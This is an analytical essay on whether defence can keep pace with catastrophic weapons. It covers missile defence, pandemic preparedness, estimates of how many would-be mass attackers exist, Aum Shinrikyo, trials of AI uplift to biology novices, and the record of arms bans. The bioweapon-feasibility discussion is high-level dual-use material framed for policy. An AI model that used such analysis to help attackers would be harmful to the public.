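Successful defence was also expensive. An Iranian drone costs around $30,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 130 drones. Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its stock of four main interceptor types since June 2025. Replacing them could take at least five years. According to an analysis cited in AP's *Recent fighting with Iran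 further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026), American forces may now fire fewer interceptors at each incoming missile, which would make it more likely that a missile gets through.

### Golden Dome in 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including attacks by Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system like the one he described would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit making up about 70 per cent of its acquisition cost. According to CBO, as quoted by Breaking Defense, the system could engage every missile in a small attack, though it might not destroy them all, and a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it.

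The Pentagon's own figure is $185 billion over ten years, for a different system. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage, due by 2028, that combines existing weapons to protect against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, adds new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that CBO's head of national security defended CBO's estimate in August, saying that it was based on the president's order and that the Pentagon had refused to meet his staff. The next day the general in charge of Golden Dome called the high outside estimates false.

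In the first big test, in June 2026, the system destroyed drones and cruise missiles, and the defence secretary declared it a complete success, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026). The orbital interceptors are at a much earlier stage. In August the general announced that 12 contractors had passed their first ground tests. But APA's *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from 30 November that the Pentagon had dropped several companies, including SpaceX, for weak results at this first milestone. SpaceX was working on control software for armed satellites. The first flight tests are planned for 2027 and an attempt to destroy a missile in flight for 2029, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

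Funding is also uncertain. In November the Senate's appropriations committee cut the president's 2027 request for Golden Dome from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the committee's view that relying on a special budget procedure threatens the programme's success. The Cato Institute, which opposes Golden Dome, cites an estimate that the United States has spent about $500 billion on defence against ballistic missiles over seven decades. Despite this, the country still relies on retaliation to deter a large Russian attack.

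### Vaccines, air filters and early detection

Unlike a missile, a pathogen that gets past defences multiplies, and vaccines usually arrive after it has spread. Britain began vaccinating people against Covid-19 in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Several governments now want to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late. Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 cases when doctors identify it, and each case infects two other people five days later. New cases then double every five days, or 20 times in 100 days, from 1,000 to about a billion. In reality, growth would slow as people stayed at home or became immune. But manufacturers would also need time to make billions of doses after the first vaccine passed its trials.

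Cleaner air could help a great deal even if it prevented only some infections. If filters and ventilation cut transmission by 29 per cent, each case would infect about 1.4 people instead of two, and new cases would double every ten days. After 100 days there would be about a million new cases in each round of infection instead of a billion. Earlier detection would also help. If each case infects two people, an outbreak takes about 33 days to grow from 10 cases to 1,000, so a monitoring system that found it at 10 cases would give vaccine makers another month.

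If measures bring the reproduction number, *R*, below 1, each introduced case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including itself, before the outbreak dies out. With *R* at 0.8 that is five cases, so an attacker who infected one person in each of 1,000 places would cause about 5,000 cases. A biological defence can therefore prevent a catastrophe even if it lets many infections through, unlike a shield against nuclear missiles. However, filtering air does little against a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insects.

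Few buildings have such protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a possible reason. Even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. A cure has to work without harming the patient, which is harder than causing harm. One study and a plausible mechanism are weak evidence for a judgement about all of biology, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. The case for air filters is somewhat stronger because filters do not depend on finding a cure, but nobody has tried them on the necessary scale.

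### What keeps a defence from catching up

Whether defence has caught up with attack depends heavily on what people measure, as the war with Iran shows. Defenders stopped most of the missiles and drones, but they spent far more than the attackers and used up interceptors faster than factories could replace them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds similar confusion in computer security, where "the balance" can mean the damage attacks cause, the incentive to attack or the difficulty of attacking. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is "probably not so useful", because the aim is to help defenders either way.

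Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered critics who thought that nobody could define or measure the balance. They defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory relative to the cost of the defender's forces. This definition works for land wars but not for a pathogen or a stolen password. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence–defence balance, specific to an aim, a form of conflict and a set of opponents. For AI, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies the factors that might affect the balance but leaves measurable indicators to future research.

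The sceptics are right that a claim such as "biotechnology favours offence" is too vague to test. Their advice to help defenders regardless is sensible for anyone choosing research projects, but less useful to a government deciding whether to allow a technology, which needs to know whether that help will ever be enough. The answer depends on specific features of the weapon and of whatever it threatens.

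Self-replication favours the attacker when protection cannot spread as fast. A computer worm copies itself, but a company can copy a software update to millions of machines overnight. Defenders cannot distribute a vaccine that quickly because they have to make and deliver billions of doses, while an attacker needs to make a contagious pathogen only once.

If one success is enough for the attacker, the defence has to become more reliable as the number of attempts grows. Cheap weapons increase that number because more people can afford to attack.

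The attacker's advantage also lasts longer when the target is slow to replace. A company may need hours to update a program but years to replace its cryptography. Buildings last for decades, and nobody knows how to build a city that a nuclear bomb would not destroy. Bostrom's easy bomb would not copy itself or end civilization in one explosion, but the bombers would keep their advantage because there would still be cities to attack. Mirror bacteria would be worse still, if the scientists who warned about them are right, because a single release could spread by itself and nobody could replace the immune systems of wild plants and animals.

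## How much harm small groups can do, and how many would do it

A defence has to be more reliable when more people attack, so the danger of a weapon depends partly on how many would use it. For a Type-1 weapon, which individuals and small groups can use, multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate:

successful attacks = population × share willing × share of those able × success rate

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If 1 per cent of them were able to build and use a bomb that destroys a city, and half of those succeeded, they would destroy 40 cities.

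If each bomb kills a million people, 40 million die, roughly half as many as died in the Second World War. That is a thirtieth of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation. But the last two percentages are guesses, and other guesses give very different results.

| Change to the example | Destroyed cities |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One person in 100,000 is willing | 400 |
| One person in 10 million is willing | 4 |
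| All of the willing are able | 4,000 |
| 0.01 per cent of the willing are able | 0.4 |
| Every attempt succeeds | 80 |
| One attempt in 20 succeeds | 4 |

A higher success rate can at most double the number of successful attacks, because half the attempts already succeed, but making the weapon easier to build can multiply that number by a hundred. In Bostrom's parable nearly everyone can build the weapon, which gives 4,000 successful attacks, several times the number of cities with a million inhabitants. The real world is safer mainly because so few people could make such a weapon.

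An average of 0.4 successful attacks is not safe if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. The chance of at least one success is about 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the average number of successes, so an average of 0.4 gives a 33 per cent chance. Reducing that to about 10 per cent requires an *m* of 0.1, which is 400 times lower than in the original example.

The formula also assumes that willing people are as capable as everyone else. If a weapon requires years of scientific training, many of the angriest and most disturbed people will never finish it, and the true number will be lower. The number will be higher if a few skilled people recruit helpers. The formula doesn't include time either. The 8,000 might all act within a year or over several decades, and anyone who fails and stays free can try again.

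### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's list of possible motives includes ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity. An extortionist wants money and so has a reason not to set off the bomb, whereas someone who wants revenge may have no demands. Bostrom also expects such attacks to become more attractive after the first one, when everybody would know they were possible. The share of willing people could therefore grow just when the authorities were least prepared. It could also grow because of repression, if Ćirković is right that tyranny creates extremists.

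Nobody has counted the people who would destroy a city if they could. Mass shooters in the United States provide a crude comparison, since guns are easy to get there and many attackers expect to die. Researchers have counted roughly 200 public shootings with at least four deaths since 1966, or somewhat less than one for every million Americans. That makes Bostrom's figure look reasonable as an order of magnitude. But many of these killers had a grudge against a particular workplace or school, and it isn't clear that they would have killed a million strangers.

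### Why halving the number of attackers may change little

Bostrom's claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent depends on how uncertain people are about future weapons. He suggests that a weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people is about equally likely to kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Whether 40 attackers succeed or only 20, they devastate civilization with any of the three deadliest weapons, because 12 successes are enough even when each kills a hundred million.

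Real weapons could fall between these five cases. If the number of successful attackers needed to cause devastation is spread evenly over *k* orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers lowers the chance of devastation by log₁₀(2)/*k*, or about 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 if *k* is 6.

Strictly, these are percentage points, which equal the share of risk removed only if devastation was almost certain to begin with. With 40 successful attackers and a *k* of 3, halving their number lowers the chance of devastation from 53 to 43 per cent, which removes nearly a fifth of the risk. Bostrom's figure therefore understates the value of reducing the number of attackers when there are few of them. Still, lowering the chance by 50 points would require cutting the number of attackers by a factor of about 32 if *k* is 3, and 1,000 if *k* is 6.

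All this assumes that somebody will invent a weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people. If small groups could never kill more than a few thousand people at a time, they would need hundreds of thousands of successful attacks to devastate civilization.

### Whether small groups are becoming deadlier

Many people in the technology industry believe that individuals can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson doubts this in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* because nobody has shown him data showing this trend for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago.

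Hanson also quotes Sandberg, who in 2018 found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg plotted an index by the military historian Trevor Dupuy that rates how many people each weapon could theoretically kill. The index rises faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 is about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay for a weapon's development. That is a fair criticism of the cost comparison, though a thief still has to get past the guards and make the weapon work.

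Records of terrorism mostly support the sceptics. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 180,000 attacks between 1970 and 2017. They killed a little over two people each on average, and about half killed nobody. But a few attacks caused so many of the deaths that the average is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Each decade has had at least one attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people.

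| Decade | One of the deadliest attacks by a non-state group | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Cinema Rex fire, Iran, 1978 | about 400 |
| 1980s | Bomb on Air India Flight 182, 1985 | 329 |
| 1990s | Bombay bombings, 1993 | 257 |
| 2000s | 11 September attacks, 2001 | nearly 3,000 |
| 2010s | Camp Speicher massacre, Iraq, 2014 | more than 1,000 |
| 2020s | Hamas-led attack on Israel, 2023 | about 1,200 |

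The last three attacks killed many more people than the first three, but two of them, in 2014 and 2023, show what small armies can do. Islamic State and Hamas, which carried them out, each had thousands of fighters and controlled territory. The 11 September attacks are better evidence of a growing danger from small groups, because 19 hijackers carried them out for about half a million dollars. They used other people's aircraft as weapons, and airlines later made that harder by strengthening cockpit doors.

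Death tolls from attacks by people acting alone show even less of a trend, and the deadliest attacker below used fire, which was available 2,000 years ago. In 1927 a man in Bath, Michigan, killed more than 40 people, most of them schoolchildren, with explosives. An arsonist killed 87 in a New York nightclub in 1990, and another killed 192 on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003. A gunman and bomber killed 77 in Norway in 2011, and a lorry driver killed 86 in Nice in 2016.

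In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin reaches the more worrying conclusion that violent groups gain power from technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available to everyone. After Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, factories producing it opened around the world, and by 1934 anarchists and revolutionaries had used dynamite for bombings in 52 countries. Attacks became more common as the price fell. The Soviet Union at first kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret, then gave it to allies and friendly rebels, and Cronin links its spread to more frequent victories by insurgents after 1945. A reviewer complained that she does not fully explain how cheaper weapons lead to more violence, since other causes of unrest were changing at the same time.

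Cronin's history is compatible with the sceptics' evidence because cheap weapons can increase the total harm by letting more people attack, even if no single attack becomes deadlier. Dynamite let more people carry out bombings, but most of the bombs killed only a few people. The Kalashnikov made insurgents more effective, but they still needed many fighters to win a war.

A flat trend is good evidence that individuals are not already becoming much more destructive, but weaker evidence against a future black ball, which could arrive as a sudden jump. The heaviest bombs of 1944 contained a few tonnes of explosive, while the Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes. Nobody could have predicted that increase by extending a chart of earlier bombs. Attackers may also have become more capable without killing more people, because policing and medicine have improved.

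### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that had money and scientists and wanted to cause mass death. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive to rule. In the early 1990s the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its wealth as high as $1 billion. Dozens of members had scientific or technical training. Both Aum and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

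Aum never obtained a nuclear weapon, and its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anybody. It made a nerve agent and used it to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Thousands more went to hospital. The arsonist in Daegu, using petrol, killed several times as many people as these two attacks did.

The cult fell short partly because making a weapon and spreading it effectively were harder than its leaders expected. Asahara kept the work within a trusted circle, which limited the expertise available. The cult also rushed the Tokyo attack, hoping to disrupt a police raid it expected, and so used a poor-quality batch and a crude method of release.

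Aum shows that money and willing scientists are not enough, but a similar group might not need much more. The cult worked for years with little interference from the police, and a better batch might have killed many more people. Some materials and equipment have also become much cheaper since 1995. Nor can one failed group show how often such groups would fail, because even if each had a 10 per cent chance of success, about nine in ten would fail.

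### Whether practical skill is still a barrier

People often attribute Aum's failures to a lack of "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to put into words. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, warns that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. When a delicate experiment fails, a scientist has to work out why and what to change, which textbooks alone cannot teach.

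Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity experts rely too much on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier to misuse. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and draw on its scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, the barrier would stop a complete beginner but not the many people who have taken practical courses in biology.

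AI could weaken the barrier by giving beginners an expert to consult at every step. Several recent studies measured this "uplift", or how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

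Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

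At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, which also suggests that AI helped. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

If AI made 1.4 times as many willing people able to attack, the number of destroyed cities in the original example would rise from 40 to 56, or to about 105 at the top of the plausible range. These figures are only a rough guide, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the trial required.

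AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (the plausible range was 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On one of these, a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices got much less out of AI than they could have.

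Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar benefit in planning. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with an internet group. Odds differ from probability, so if 10 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 34 per cent of the AI group would have done so. UK AISI also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better, but it gives no figures.

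One explanation for the gap between how much AI helps at a desk and how much it helps in a laboratory is that it can supply knowledge but not skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that skill is often the main obstacle for untrained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

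But in the 2025 trial, AI also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before using them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29 but only 21 per cent of the 56, so a lack of practical skill explains fewer of the failures than the original analysis suggested.

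The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have given the others the same success rate. Still, the finding matters because AI companies can correct bad advice much faster than beginners can gain experience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they expect new trials to find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that today's models would be equally unhelpful.

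It may also be more useful to study experts in neighbouring fields than beginners. The review suggests that these experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. There are far fewer of them, but they already have laboratory skills and can recognise a wrong answer more easily. A small improvement for them could raise the estimated risk of attack more than a large improvement for people who would fail anyway.

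### The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a single biological attack or accident, beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died.

Pinker argued that an event with no precedent is unlikely to happen in any short period. He counted only two successful biological attacks by terrorists: the Rajneeshee cult's poisoning of 751 people in Oregon in 1984, which killed nobody, and the American anthrax letters of 2001. He also thought very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would suffer bombings and sabotage daily.

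Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. Pinker wins the bet if the virus passed to humans from animals without any laboratory involvement, but Rees has a strong claim if it escaped from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. The bet was unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it some 18 months into the pandemic. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would be the wrong result.

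Even a win for Rees would reveal little about the apocalyptic residual, because a laboratory accident could cause the disaster without anyone wanting to kill. A win for Pinker would be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of such a disaster were 5 per cent a year, there would be about an 81 per cent chance of four years without one, but a disaster within 14 years would be slightly more likely than not.

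## Whether bans on technologies have held

A ban can keep a weapon away from many of the people who would use it, if governments and scientists obey the ban. Over the past half-century governments have banned germ weapons, poison gas, blinding lasers, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and, in many countries, the birth of gene-edited children. Sandberg looked at a longer list, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and concluded that "None of the bans have been watertight." But a ban that is sometimes broken can still achieve most of its purpose, depending on how much harm each violation does.

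### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that more American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale.

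The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug business, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

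The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Soviet Union was a permanent member, so it could have vetoed an investigation of itself. When Russia complained in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, the United States, Britain and France voted against an investigation.

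Comoros and Kiribati joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 2025, bringing its membership to 190, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. NTI counts four more countries that have signed without ratifying and five that have done neither. The US State Department (2025) has compliance concerns about China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It judges that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), and accuses China's military of continuing research with possible military uses, according to the Washington Times (2025). These are one government's assessments of its rivals, and no international inspector can check them.

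Negotiations on a binding inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and members began a new attempt to strengthen the convention in 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that by late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. The agreed parts won't stand unless delegates accept the whole text, which any member can block, and Iran and Russia have raised objections. The working group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Even if the report is adopted, it would set up a scientific advisory body and more talks about verification, but it would not provide for inspectors.

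Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks people underrate the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological weapons never became as common as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. He may be right, but the doubts about the weapons' military value that persuaded Nixon to give them up would have deterred other governments too, even without a treaty.

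### Poison gas

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforce compliance checks under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. They check what members declare, watch them destroy it and visit civilian chemical plants. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) put the worldwide total destroyed at more than 72,300 tonnes. The convention has 193 members. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as outside it.

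Inspectors could count only the weapons that governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared weapons at 26 sites, destroyed them under supervision and went on using gas. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes the Assad government's continuous attempts to mislead inspectors. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any member before.

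The inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). Syria regained its vote in July, and AP (2026) reported that month that inspectors had reason to suspect another 100 sites. L'Orient Today reports that in August they watched Syria destroy 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified there since 2014.

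Other violations continue. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in England and of using riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops, and asked Sudan to investigate allegations there. Russia denies using chemical weapons. OPCW laboratories have confirmed the tear gas CS in three sets of samples from the Ukrainian front, but the missions involved were not meant to establish who had used it. Police may lawfully use CS, so governments keep stocks of it, which inspectors have no right to check routinely.

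The organisation is also short of money. In October 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments, particularly by the United States, might force it to cut core work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

Chemical weapons are of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and explosives are usually a good substitute, which helps explain why large armies were willing to destroy their stocks. They were more useful to Assad, who was fighting a civil war against towns where people had no masks, and to assassins who needed only a few drops.

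### Blinding lasers and refrigerants

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted on 13 October 1995 and in force since 30 July 1998, prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross as calling this the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale in 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

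The protocol has roughly 110 members and no inspectors, yet nobody has documented a large breach. Armies gave up little, because they could still shoot enemy soldiers and use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. They could also keep "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and which Sandberg thinks may partly circumvent the ban. In November 2026, members were supposed to review how well they were carrying out the parent convention, but disputes over procedure prevented the review, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

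The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were far more useful than blinding lasers. The best-known group, CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols and filled insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, and a fund helped pay for the change. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Every member of the UN has joined, and use of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

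When the Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, manufacturers could sell substitutes, and governments allowed exemptions for uses where substitutes took longer, such as asthma inhalers. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol's members agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

This ban was also broken. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Scientists could detect the violation by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, without anyone having to inspect a factory.

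### Gene-edited babies

No worldwide treaty covers heritable changes to human embryos. Laws in 70 countries prohibit them, according to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would make such changes.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but the public learned of them only after the girls were born. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since He's project ended.

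Most couples who carry a genetic disease have an alternative to editing embryos, because a clinic can test their embryos and implant an unaffected one, but this does not always work. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, whose family carries a mutation that leads to bowel cancer. She and her husband got one healthy embryo from several rounds of fertility treatment, and she miscarried. They have invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company, and donated three embryos to its research.

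Safety was one of the main reasons for the ban, and that reason is getting weaker. The technique He Jiankui used can cause large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt reports two new studies from 2026 that edited embryos with a method that changes a single letter of DNA, though scientists warn that major obstacles remain. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* counted three start-ups with ambitions in this field in 2025. One closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin, which hopes to persuade Congress to lift its restriction. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears clinics will open in countries with looser rules. The ban has had only one known offender in eight years, but during that time the technique was crude and few parents wanted it, so this record is a poor guide to how the ban would cope with a safer technique.

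### The guns of Tokugawa Japan

Advocates of restraint often cite Japan as a country that gave up a weapon it wanted. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, and Feenberg similarly describes the government collecting the country's guns. Much of the story's popularity comes from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in huge numbers. In Perrin's telling, the country then went back to the sword.

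Historians of Japan seriously doubt that the Tokugawa shoguns abolished guns. The shoguns licensed gunmakers and restricted who could own a gun, but lords kept arsenals, and both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers commonly used guns to keep boar and deer off their crops, and that in some domains villagers owned more guns than the lord's own forces did. Gunmaking declined mainly because Japan had no major war for the next two centuries. Tokugawa Japan is therefore evidence that a strong government can license a weapon in peacetime, but it offers little evidence of whether rivals would give up a weapon they expected to need.

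### What the better bans had in common

Leaving Japan aside, the five bans can be compared on three features that might explain how well they held.

| Ban | Value to most users | Substitute | Does cheating show? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low | Other weapons | Rarely | One vast secret breach, others suspected |
| Chemical weapons | Low | Explosives | Attacks often, hidden stocks rarely | Declared stocks gone, repeated use |
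| Blinding lasers | Low | Bullets, dazzlers | If soldiers are blinded | No large breach known |
| CFCs | High | Affordable replacements | Yes, in the air | About 99 per cent gone, one large breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Low but rising | Embryo testing | Only if someone reveals it | One known offender |

Bans can hold even on useful technologies, such as CFCs, which were in millions of homes. Substitutes probably matter a great deal, but some kind of substitute existed in all five cases, so their existence cannot explain why some bans did better than others. One difference between the CFC ban and the germ-weapons ban is how visible cheating was. But the laser ban has held without inspectors, and visibility did not stop Assad from using chemical weapons, because his ally Russia could veto punishment at the Security Council. Visibility helps only if someone who sees the cheating is able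 and willing to act on it.

The column on usefulness also hides differences between users. Most armies had little use for gas or germs, but Assad saw a use for gas and the Soviet leadership saw one for germs, and both broke the bans. A ban is most likely to fail with whoever gains most from breaking it, and the average user's opinion of a weapon is a poor guide to theirs.

The three explanations overlap too much for five cases to separate them, and Sandberg's longer list gives some support to all three. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. Most countries ban human cloning, and hardly anyone wants it. A 1977 treaty forbids severe environmental modification as a weapon, but nobody has made weather control militarily useful anyway. American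 controls on exporting encryption largely failed in the 1990s, because businesses wanted the software and anyone could copy it.

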